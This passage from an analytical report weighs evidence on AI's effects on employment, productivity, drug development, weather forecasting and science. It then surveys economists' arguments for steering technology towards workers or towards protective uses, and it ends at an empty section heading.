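Three studies of AI and employment seem to disagree. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total employment there has not discernibly fallen.

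The American research began with *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which the same three Stanford economists used monthly records from ADP, a large payroll company. They compared jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same firms. If a firm froze all hiring because of high interest rates, both kinds of job would shrink, and the comparison would not show an effect of AI. But anything else that hit exposed jobs in particular could still look like an effect of AI. For example, technology companies hired too many programmers during the pandemic, and programming is one of the most exposed jobs.

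Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in 2023 and 2024, and matched their answers to government records. They compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not, before and after ChatGPT came out. Users said they saved about 3% of their working time on average, but the study ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than 1%. This is good evidence about people who already had jobs, but it would mostly miss graduates whom nobody hired, because they would not be in an exposed job when surveyed. The data also end before coding agents spread widely.

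The French result shows how hiring can fall without much change in total employment. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, and each year ten leave and it hires ten more, four of them young. If this year it hires six older people, as normal, but only two young ones, its hiring of young people has halved, but it still has 98 employees. An economist could easily miss a 2% fall among the usual fluctuations. Employers in France also find it hard to dismiss permanent staff, so we would expect a change to appear first in hiring.

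The American figure is smaller than it sounds for the same reason. If people aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of the jobs in an occupation, a 19% shortfall among them amounts to only 1.5% of its total employment. So all three results could be true, with employers keeping their experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners. The results also fit a weak job market for graduates in which AI plays a small part. In the first version of the American study, the gap was 13% in 2025. If the two figures are comparable, the gap has widened as AI has improved, so temporary effects of the pandemic are less likely to be the main cause.

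An employment gap between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs does not show that the economy has lost jobs. A firm that hires a graduate as a salesperson instead of a programmer widens the gap without cutting anyone's job. Announcements of AI layoffs are also poor evidence. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan reports that in every case he and Kapoor examined among software companies, the firm was under financial pressure and found AI convenient to blame.

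### Radiologists and translators

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within about five years AI would read scans better than they could. Narayanan points out that the number of radiologists has grown instead, and that they have adopted AI enthusiastically. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and that radiologists' average income was 48% higher than in 2015. Radiologists spend only part of their day reading images. They also talk to patients and other doctors, and take responsibility for the diagnosis. As scans become quicker and cheaper to read, doctors order more of them.

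Translation is a harder test, because producing text is most of the job and machines have done it well for nearly a decade. Narayanan says that employment of human translators has stayed roughly stable, partly because the supply of material to translate is nearly endless. But *Lost in Translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compared American regions where people used Google Translate more and less, and estimated that without it, the country would have gained about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023. Employment figures also don't show that rates of pay have fallen or that some translators now mostly correct a machine's draft.

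The two occupations are good evidence against the idea that a profession disappears soon after AI can do its central task. They are weaker evidence about AI that could do the rest of the job too. Narayanan also cites bank tellers, whose numbers grew after cash machines took over one of their tasks, because banks could afford to open more branches. Their numbers fell later, when phone banking replaced the whole visit to a branch.

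### National output

AI can raise a country's output in two ways. Building data centres adds to output during construction, even if nobody ever uses them. AI can also help people produce more per hour, a gain that can continue after construction stops. Only this rise in productivity would be evidence that AI is transforming the economy.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that the building boom has so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%. The gain is small for one of the largest peacetime investment booms in the country's history, mainly because most of the money goes on imports. When a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $70 million of it pays for chips from abroad, only the other $30 million counts towards American GDP. The boom has also pushed up share prices, and people who own shares spend more when they feel richer. Including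 that extra spending raises the estimate to about 0.6%. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

National statistics could easily miss a moderate gain. Suppose half of all workers saved 3% of their time, as the Danish users said they did, and spent it producing more. Output per hour would rise by about 1.5%. Spread over three years, that is half a percentage point a year, and American productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to AI. Firms that are reorganising can also look less productive at first, because they pay staff to redesign the work before the changes produce anything to sell.

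Output statistics can rule out a large effect from AI more easily than they can detect a small one. If AI were already adding five percentage points to annual productivity growth, the increase would be obvious. Explosive growth has therefore not begun, but output figures cannot distinguish Acemoglu's forecast from one several times higher.

AI can be harmful even if its effect on output is small, as Jones argued when discussing weak links. Anthropic already blocks or limits Fable 5.2's answers on some topics in biology and cybersecurity because people could misuse the model to build bioweapons or launch large cyberattacks.

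### Evidence that would separate a slow change from a fast one

Most of what economists can see today fits both the slow and the fast account. Under both, test scores and investment rise sharply while productivity hardly changes. On the slow account, this happens because firms take decades to reorganise. On the fast account, it is temporary and happens because AI that can do whole projects is so new. Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, and the studies of employment use data from before then. The AI Futures Project also expects the largest early effects inside AI companies, which would barely show up in national statistics. A fall in entry-level jobs would fit both accounts too, since a firm might cut entry-level hiring as a cautious first use of a new tool or as the first step towards replacing everyone.

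The two accounts differ more about what happens after AI has become good at a kind of work.

| Evidence | If the change takes decades | If AI soon replaces whole workers |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on human freelancers, once AI can do nearly all of their projects | Holds up for years as the work changes | Falls sharply within a year or two |
| Reliability | Improves slowly, one weakness at a time | Improves broadly with each new model |
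| Employment in exposed jobs | Beginners struggle, experienced staff mostly stay | Experienced staff lose jobs too |
| Productivity outside the AI industry | Rises by perhaps a percentage point a year | Rises by several points a year, and keeps accelerating |

Freelance work should provide the earliest evidence of how quickly the economy adapts to AI. A client who wants a logo or an animation needs no licence, clinical trial or new building to switch from a person to an AI, and can do it with the next order. If agents reach 90% on the Remote Labor Index and clients still spend as much on people for the same kinds of project three years later, the prediction of rapid change will have failed in the market where it was most likely to hold. If that spending collapses within a year, the claim that adaptation takes decades will be wrong for this kind of work. Hospitals and courts could still take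 decades, because they face constraints that are mostly absent from the freelance market.

Productivity data would be more decisive but would take longer to interpret, since statisticians revise their figures for years and one good year could be luck. The Epoch index would respond much sooner if AI began to accelerate its own development. But Narayanan and Kapoor's account also allows for rapid gains in capability, so a jump in the index would support only part of the case for a fast transformation.

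## The case that the benefits will be large

People who expect AI to bring very large benefits mostly point to science and medicine, where better research could save lives even if it added little to economic output. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, makes this case most fully. It predicts that powerful AI will let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

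### A century of biology in a decade

The five to ten years start when "powerful AI" arrives. Amodei uses the term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks on anything a person could do at a computer, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026. His September 2026 forecast of cures for most major diseases within five to ten years suggests he thinks it has arrived or soon will.

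The essay then asks how much all this intelligence would help. An air force that is short of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and economists would say that the marginal return to pilots is low. Amodei proposes thinking about "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way. As intelligence becomes abundant, other things will run short and limit progress:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow at their own pace and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones
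- data, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them
- complexity, since nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead
- people, including their laws, habits and governments
- the laws of physics

Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by inventing tests on cells that replace animal experiments.

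Amodei's case for a tenfold speed-up starts from the claim that a few discoveries, about one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as CRISPR gene editing. The same people often make several of them, which suggests that skill counts for more than luck. Some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so copies of an AI could work on them at the same time. Amodei doubts that progress could be a hundred times as fast, because experiments would still take time.

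This argument relies on hindsight. After a discovery, the clues that pointed to it are easy to see, but the clues to many ideas that failed probably looked just as good, so smarter researchers would still have to test all of those ideas.

Some of Amodei's specific predictions go further than his general one. He thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more, and notes that death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, 100 years of progress would cut the death rate by 87%, and a 95% cut would take almost 150 years. He also suggests lifespans could double to 150, noting that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. But that rise came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood, and Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing would require different methods.

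Amodei believes market forces make many of the benefits almost inevitable unless the risks derail everything, which is one reason he talks more about the risks. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay on those risks, uses the same definition of powerful AI as his earlier essay on the benefits, *Machines of Loving Grace*. Prakash Narayanan, a techno-optimist who puts the chance of doom at zero, relies on market competition to provide safety as well as benefits. They could agree on every prediction about medicine and still disagree about whether competition between AI companies reduces the danger or adds to it.

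### How much intelligence alone could speed up research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turned Amodei's phrase into a model. (Jones is at Northwestern University; the Jones who wrote about weak links is at Stanford.) The model treats research as a set of tasks in which the slowest hold back the rest. Suppose AI makes some tasks practically free, and a laboratory spends the money it saves on the others. If the bottlenecks are as strong as in a harmonic mean, the result simplifies to

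largest possible speed-up = 1 / r²

where r is the share of today's research budget that pays for tasks AI cannot improve. This is the same arithmetic as in the ten-task economy when displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks.

Wages are about two thirds of research spending, and the rest pays for equipment, materials and buildings. Jones works through several cases:

| What becomes practically free | r | Largest speed-up |
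|---|---|---|
| Half of the non-labour tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All of the non-labour tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| All of those and a quarter of researchers' tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| All of those and 90% of researchers' tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

Amodei's tenfold speed-up would require r to be below about 0.32. It would also require AI to take over more than half of what researchers do, even if every machine in the laboratory became infinitely productive.

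Jones expects this to be much easier in pure mathematics or software than in drug development, where experiments are a large share of the work. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) likewise attributes AI's slower gains in biology to the need for laboratory work. Amodei responds that AI will be a "virtual biologist" that chooses the experiments and directs robots or people to carry them out, as well as analysing the data. That could automate most of the thinking, but someone would still have to pay for the experiments and wait for them to finish.

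The model's estimate of how strong the bottlenecks are comes from comparing research teams made up of different people, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. The model also holds the research budget fixed, although governments and companies might spend far more if each dollar achieved more.

### From a target to an approved drug

To make a new drug, researchers usually start by choosing a target, such as a protein that they think drives a disease. They design a molecule that acts on it, then test the molecule in cells and animals, and then in people in three phases. Finally, a regulator decides whether doctors may prescribe it. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, puts the whole process at up to 15 years and $2.6 billion.

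AI has shortened the part of drug development that comes before human trials. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) describes the first drug to complete a phase 2a trial after AI had both found the target and designed the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Getting from the target to a molecule ready for preclinical testing took 18 months, while older methods take three to four years.

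General-purpose models can now do some of the design work as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes an experiment in which GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five targets, some involved in cancer and immune diseases. The model wrote code that generated the proteins' shapes. A specialised model then proposed sequences of amino acids that would fold into those shapes, and others helped choose which designs to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (about 11%) bound to their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). One target accounted for just over half of the successes, and another for only one.

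RFdiffusion, a specialised model, had higher success rates in its original study, though these rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs before testing them. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect language models partly reproduce proteins from their training data. OpenAI's best evidence against this is that, for the same new shape, the model proposed two sequences that differed in 44 places, and both showed signs of binding.

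Most important for Amodei's argument, researchers could switch the model between kinds of protein work just by changing the prompt, as they would need to with a virtual biologist. But binding is an early test, and a protein that binds to its target may still be toxic, or the target may have little to do with the disease.

The trials themselves have changed much less. The usual times for the three phases, listed below, come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

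| Step | Usual time | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and designing a molecule | Three to four years | 18 months in one well-known case |
| Phase 1, mainly safety | Several months | More drugs pass |
| Phase 2, first signs that the drug works | Several months to two years | More drugs may pass |
| Phase 3, large trials | One to four years | Too few AI drugs to tell |
| Approval | Often under a year | No AI-discovered drug fully approved by October 2026 |

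AI might help more by preventing failures than by saving time. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that regulators approve only about 12% of drug candidates, a rate that has hardly changed in decades. At biotech companies built around AI, 45% of drugs advance from phase 2, compared with 29% across the industry, according to PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion*. If every company matched that 45% and nothing else changed, about 19% of candidates would win approval, yielding over 50% more new drugs from the same number of candidates.

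However, the 45% comes from limited data, and these companies may have chosen easier diseases. Bilodeau warns that the better results of AI drugs in phase 1 may not last, citing a drug for the nerve disease ALS that failed to get beyond an early trial. The lung drug's encouraging phase 2a trial had only 71 patients. Drug companies also seem cautious, as Singh found that they paid only 2% of the advertised price up front in several of the largest AI partnerships of 2025.

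Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is the closest to approval, and Takeda expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027. Takeda says about 70% of patients in two phase 3 trials had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that in another trial, more than 35% of patients taking zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the rate for a rival pill. But people disagree about whether to call zasocitinib an AI drug, because the company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics simulations. The rival pill acts on the same protein, so zasocitinib is better evidence that computers can improve a molecule than that AI can find a new way to treat a disease.

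Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The statistics support him, because weaker effects take larger trials to detect. If half of patients recover without treatment, a trial needs about 1,560 people in each group to show reliably that a drug raises the recovery rate to 55%. If the drug raised it to 90%, 17 in each group would be enough. Amodei also points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and thinks an excellent drug could get through the whole process in about a year.

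Trials also have to check for harm, and a better drug doesn't make rare side effects easier to find. If a side effect affects one person in a thousand, a trial needs to treat about 3,000 people with the drug to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Zasocitinib works very well, yet Takeda's evidence comes from nearly 3,000 patients, with results up to a year after treatment began. A drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease would take far longer to test than one that clears skin, unless researchers found an early sign that reliably predicted who would develop the disease.

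Some companies hope to avoid clinical trials that would fail by simulating them first. KSL reports that one of them, BioinvestGPT, gave Reuters its predictions for several major trials in advance and got five of the first six right. Random guesses would do at least that well about one time in nine, so this is weak evidence. If such predictions proved reliable, companies could save a large part of the $140 billion a year they spend on trials, or use it to test better drugs.

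### Hurricane forecasts

AI is further along in weather forecasting than in medicine. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind model's three-day hurricane forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In September the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported that the model had so far predicted the paths of the season's storms better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days. It had predicted the storms' strength about as well as the center had.

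An extra day of warning gives people more time to evacuate. AI probably improved these forecasts so quickly because meteorologists have decades of data and find out within days whether a forecast was right. The center could also start using a better model without running a trial on thousands of people. But AI has extended forecasts by days rather than months, as we would expect from Amodei's point about chaotic systems.

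### Whether AI speeds up science

In July 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Could AI slow science?* that AI might slow scientific progress. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by the available measures, progress has been constant or has slowed. For example, the share of Nobel-winning discoveries that were less than 20 years old fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that every such measure has flaws. The Nobel figures could also mean that important discoveries now take longer to recognise.

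Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that science is slowing down partly because scientists publish too much. Nobody can read all the new papers, so researchers pay most attention to work that is already famous. Universities reward people for publishing often, which encourages safe projects. AI could make both problems worse by making papers easier to produce. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay. They also worry about undetected mistakes, since machine learning had already led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. Better predictions could also keep scientists using a wrong theory, much as astronomers kept the Earth at the centre of their model of the universe by adding more circles to it.

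Some later findings fit this account. Scientists who started writing with language models produced 24 to 89% more papers, depending on their field and background, according to *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026). But many of the new manuscripts had complex language and little substance. A study by James Evans and co-authors, described in Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, found that AI helps scientists' careers while narrowing the range of questions they study. However, the scientists who wrote with language models cited a wider variety of earlier work, including newer and less famous papers.

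Another study, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found little change in either direction. Writers now use "underscore" more and "good" less, but most longer trends continued after ChatGPT came out. Computer science papers have become more alike, but this began years before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. A similar trend in biomedical papers came mostly from standard passages about licences and authors' roles. The study is good evidence that AI has not yet damaged scientific writing on a large scale. It is much weaker evidence about discoveries, because a paper announcing a cure for Alzheimer's could have the same structure and vocabulary as one reporting that a drug failed.

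A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay was about the language models of 2025, while the leaders they criticised were talking about much stronger future AI. The mathematical proofs of November 2026 support this objection, since they settled questions that people had failed to answer for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor might still ask whether mathematicians understand more as a result. They cite William Thurston, who proved so many of the main theorems in one field that other mathematicians left it, and much of their understanding was lost.

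Understanding matters less when the goal is a practical result, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say of weather forecasting. Patients can also benefit from a drug that nobody fully understands. But clinical trials are a bottleneck, like the toll booth in Narayanan and Kapoor's analogy. If AI doubles the number of promising molecules but companies can afford to test only as many as before, patients will benefit only if the molecules they test are better.

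### Benefits that GDP misses

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures the market value of what an economy produces, not the value of being alive. Suppose 10,000 people a year get a disease that costs $50,000 each to treat and takes ten years off their lives, and then a company invents a pill that cures it for $1,000. Annual spending on the disease falls from $500 million to $10 million. GDP need not fall, because doctors can treat other patients instead. The people cured each year gain a total of 100,000 years of life, a benefit of $10 billion if a year of life is worth $100,000. GDP would include only what they produced in those years, and if they had retired, GDP per person would fall slightly.

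GDP can also miss the benefits of free services. Someone who gets good advice about a tenancy dispute from a free chatbot, instead of paying a lawyer $300, is better off, but GDP falls by $300 unless they spend the money on something else. Similarly, a family that escapes a hurricane because of a better forecast doesn't buy the forecast, so GDP doesn't directly count its value to them. Statisticians try to adjust for changes in quality and price, but this is hard when a new product replaces something very different.

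Huge benefits can come with modest economic growth, as they did in the twentieth century. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 years, by Amodei's figures, while income per person in the richest countries grew by only about 2% a year. Acemoglu could therefore be right that AI will add less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth, even if AI also prevents millions of early deaths.

Acemoglu's forecast is harder to reconcile with the AI that Amodei describes. Millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner could do much besides medical research. For output to still grow slowly, bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy would have to be very strong. Large benefits and modest growth are more likely to occur together if AI becomes extremely useful in medicine and a few other fields but cannot replace most workers.

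## The argument that benefits depend on the direction of development

Amodei expects market forces to deliver many of AI's benefits, but some economists doubt that market forces will create good jobs. A hospital could use the same AI to replace its nurses or to let them treat patients who now need a doctor. Both uses could raise output, but only the second makes nurses' skills more valuable. Supporters of the steering view want taxes, research funding and laws to encourage the second kind of use.

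### How output can rise while wages fall

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, separate three effects of technology on workers. Displacement is the loss of tasks to machines. The productivity effect increases demand for the tasks people still do, because lower costs lead to lower prices and more sales. Wages can fall if displacement outweighs the productivity effect. The third effect, reinstatement, happens when technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines, such as designing websites after the internet arrived.

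Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Steering Technological Progress*, use a formula in which the first two effects compete. An economy has K machines and L workers, and the machines do a share A of all tasks:

output = (K / A)^A × (L / (1 − A))^(1 − A)

The machines' owners get a share A of the output and workers get the rest. With 100 machines and 100 workers, the formula gives these rounded results:

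| Share of tasks automated | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 138 | 125 | 14 |
| 20% | 165 | 132 | 33 |
| 30% | 184 | 129 | 55 |
| 40% | 196 | 118 | 78 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 |

Going from 10% to 20% raises output by 19% and wages by 6%, so everyone gains. Going from 40% to 50% raises output by only 2% and cuts wages by 15%. Competing firms would still go to 50%, where output is highest.

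Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" if it displaces workers while saving little, as the last step in the table does. Self-checkout tills are a common example. The shop needs fewer cashiers, but customers do the scanning themselves and prices hardly change. A mediocre machine can therefore be worse for wages than an excellent one, because the excellent one would make people richer and increase their demand for other work.

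More machines would not help workers in this model. If the number of machines doubled to 200, firms would automate two thirds of the tasks and output would rise to 300, but workers would still get 100 in total. This result assumes that machines can do any task and that nobody invents new tasks. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that a government could reduce the automated share without blocking any machine, by encouraging inventions that create new tasks for people.

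Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to explain why American employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades. They attributed the slowdown to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. They inferred these effects from changes in what industries paid for labour, so the evidence is indirect.

### From handloom weavers to data scientists

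In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and his MIT colleague Simon Johnson argue that new technology has not automatically made most people better off. Workers gained when it created a need for their skills and when they had enough power to claim a share of the profits.

British weavers are a clear example. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) describe in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* how spinning machines made yarn so cheap that employers at first needed more weavers. Then weaving moved into factories too, and weavers' earnings fell by two thirds in the early nineteenth century. The mills mostly hired children and unmarried women, because the machines required little skill. British wages eventually rose as railways, offices and new industries created better work.

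In 2018, more than six in ten US workers had specialities that did not exist in 1940. Until about 1980, much of this new work was in skilled factory and office jobs open to people without degrees. After 1980, automation mostly displaced factory and clerical workers, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial. Labour's share of the value produced in US manufacturing fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016, though competition from imports probably contributed.

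This history is strong evidence that workers can wait decades to benefit from rising output, but weaker evidence that anyone can choose a better path in advance, since the people who built the railways were not trying to help weavers. *Power and Progress* gives an important role to trade unions and wider voting rights, but these affected who received the gains more than they affected which machines inventors built.

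### Why firms might choose the wrong tools

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. A skill has to be scarce as well as useful to pay well. American air traffic controllers earn about $145,000 a year and school crossing guards about $40,000, largely because almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard in three days.

They imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The first lets "any kid with a screwdriver" do repairs, so airlines save money and mechanics' pay falls. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose rare faults, but it also helps beginners compete with experienced staff. The third teaches mechanics to repair spacecraft, where demand is growing and there is almost nobody to displace. Only the third is clearly good for workers, and the three economists admit such cases are unusual.

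They give several reasons why firms might automate too much. One is that a firm whose staff have rare knowledge has to pay them well, so it can increase its profits by making them replaceable. Suppose its staff produce goods worth $10 million and earn $6 million. If a new process produces goods worth only $9 million but lowers the wage bill to $4 million, profit rises from $4 million to $5 million, while society becomes $1 million poorer.

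Taxes can have a similar effect, because the American system taxes labour more heavily than equipment and software. Suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $110 in machinery, and taxes add 25% to the wages and 5% to the machinery. The worker then costs the firm $125 and the machine costs $115.50, so the firm buys the machine, although employing the worker would have used fewer resources.

Developers also have their own reasons to favor automation. Large AI companies already know how to sell it, and start-ups build products those companies might want to buy. Acemoglu and colleagues add that the field treats artificial general intelligence as its highest goal, so researchers aim to match people instead of helping them. Benchmarks reinforce this when they test AI working alone. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) proposes grading how much people and AI achieve together, which would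 give developers a reason to compete on that measure.

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson made the best-known argument against building AI to imitate people in *The Turing Trap* (2022), named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. He argues that if the ancient Greeks had automated all the work of their time, they would have had pottery and clothing without effort, but none of the goods that people have invented since. He also argues that people who are still needed can insist on a share of what AI produces, while people whom AI has replaced depend on whoever controls it.

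The first argument is weaker against AI that can do research, because such a system could invent new goods as well as make existing ones. The second argument would become stronger as AI improved. Brynjolfsson's work on young people's employment, discussed earlier, gives the distinction some support. In its 2025 version, employment fell mainly in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks, and much less where they used it for assistance.

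### What governments could do, and when redistribution is cheaper

Brynjolfsson prefers broad tax and training incentives to rules about particular technologies, so that firms can still find out in the market which tools work. Korinek and Stiglitz would also reduce taxes on labour, and have governments direct some publicly funded AI research towards helping workers. They think better guidance could influence entrepreneurs who already want to do good.

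Acemoglu and colleagues suggest nine policies, beginning with health care and education. Governments pay for 43% of American health spending and 92% of school spending, so they could buy tools that help nurses and teachers do more. The other proposals include equal taxes on labour and machinery, tougher antitrust enforcement, and legal rights for workers over the expertise that companies use to train AI. The economists would also loosen licensing rules, since a nurse gains little from a better tool if only doctors may legally do the task.

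The strongest economic objection is that a government could let firms produce as much as possible and then share out the money. In the table, if firms automate 50% of tasks and the government takes 18 from owners and gives it to workers, workers end up with 118, the same as if the government had held automation at 40%. Owners end up with 82 instead of 78.

Korinek and Stiglitz prove this in general for transfers that cost nothing. Real taxes are costly to collect and discourage some useful work and investment. In this example, holding automation at 40% is the better way to help workers if more than about 18% of the money is lost in the process. Large transfers may also be hard to sustain politically, and they do not replace the sense of identity and purpose that many people get from work. Firms tend to ignore the loss of identity and purpose because it doesn't appear in their accounts.

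The value of steering AI development also depends on how capable AI becomes. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) finds that steering becomes more valuable as technology starts to devalue labour, but less valuable beyond a critical point, because even doubling wages helps very little once they are a tiny part of people's income. Policy should then rely more on redistribution, and steering should aim at human well-being instead of labour productivity. The paper's 2025 version recommends steering in the short term while building new systems for the long term.

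So the steering argument is stronger under some forecasts than others. Acemoglu and colleagues think AGI is distant and that AI will usually be better at helping experts than at replacing them, because an automated system has to be nearly flawless and an assistant does not. Since their paper came out in February 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen to 41.3%, which makes replacing people look more practical for some kinds of work. Their advice to prepare for several possible futures depends less on their forecast, since many of the proposed policies would be useful even if AGI came sooner than they expect.

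### Protective technologies before dangerous ones

Other people want to steer technology to reduce the risk of human extinction. In 2002, Nick Bostrom proposed doing this through differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, gives the example of computer security, where people could in principle invent new defences before new attacks. Similarly, better air filters in public buildings could limit the spread of an engineered virus even if nobody knew in advance which virus it would be.

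Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version called "d/acc" in the essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defensive, decentralised or differential. Buterin wants faster progress on vaccines, secure software and tools that help people judge what is true. He also wants these defences to work without giving one government or company control over everyone else, because he considers such concentrated power dangerous in itself.

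In a June 2026 keynote at the Bank of England, Korinek treated avoiding harm and changing the distribution of income as separate reasons to steer technological development. He recommended taxing harms such as safety risks as directly as possible. To influence incomes, he recommended favouring technologies that use labour, whenever redistribution is costly.

An AI tool can be good for wages but bad for human survival, or the reverse, so steering development towards one goal can favour different tools from steering it towards the other. An AI assistant that lets a junior laboratory technician do advanced virology would make the technician more valuable, but it could also help a terrorist make a pathogen. An AI that finds and repairs software flaws without human help could put security engineers out of work while making hospitals and power stations much safer.

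The two kinds of steering also differ in how useful partial success is. If only half of hospitals buy AI that helps nurses, the nurses at those hospitals still benefit. A vaccine developed after an engineered virus has spread around the world comes too late for many people. Protective technology also has to help defenders more than attackers, and many AI abilities are useful to both. For example, a program that finds software flaws helps defenders only if they repair the flaws before someone else exploits them.

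### Whether competition and physics set the direction

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose model of explosive growth appears earlier in this report, founded the start-up Mechanize with Matthew Barnett to automate the whole economy. In a 2025 post, *The future of AI is already written*, the founders argue that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order regardless of what anyone chooses. Drago quotes the post at length to rebut it.

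The founders first point out that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible. By their estimate, the computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. Societies that had no contact with each other also made many of the same inventions. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found cities with street grids, irrigation, tax officials and professional armies.

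The founders accept that governments can restrain a technology that has good substitutes. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas also produce electricity, but many still built nuclear weapons because nothing else was as powerful. The founders put AI that replaces workers in the same category as nuclear weapons. They expect it to outcompete AI that only assists people, so they think that if one company refuses to build it, another will.

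Drago, who co-founded the company Workshop Labs, replies that societies often miss useful inventions. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never built carts, and the recipe for Roman concrete was lost for nearly two thousand years. These examples count against a law of history that makes useful inventions inevitable, but they are weak evidence about modern companies, which compete worldwide and can copy one another within months.

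Drago's example of renewable energy is better. Governments and investors supported wind and solar power for years while both were more expensive than fossil fuels, and both are now competitive. The change would probably have come much later without that support, but it lasted because renewable energy became cheap enough to survive without constant help. For human-AI collaboration to follow the same path, people working with AI would need to remain competitive with AI working alone. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research in which some combinations of a person and an AI did better than either alone, while others did worse than one of them alone.

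Even if Mechanize is right about the long run, timing could matter a great deal. Full automation would affect a 50-year-old worker very differently from someone who has already retired. Differential technological development requires only changing the order of inventions, such as having a vaccine a few years before the corresponding weapon. Drago points out that in deciding to hasten automation, Mechanize's founders assume that people can influence its pace.

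Kulveit argues in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that the founders also overlook the possibility that humanity will get better at coordinating. If governments could enforce an agreement, no company would have to assume that a rival would build whatever it refused to build. That would remove one of the founders' main reasons for thinking the outcome is fixed, though governments are far from certain to manage it.

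People can believe that technology sets its own course without being optimistic about the result. The founders of Mechanize consider full automation both inevitable and desirable. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, also describes himself as a technological determinist, but he fears a world where governments no longer need their citizens' labour. People would then have to rely on the kindness of rulers, or on political power that no longer had an economic basis.

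### Whether planners can tell which tools help

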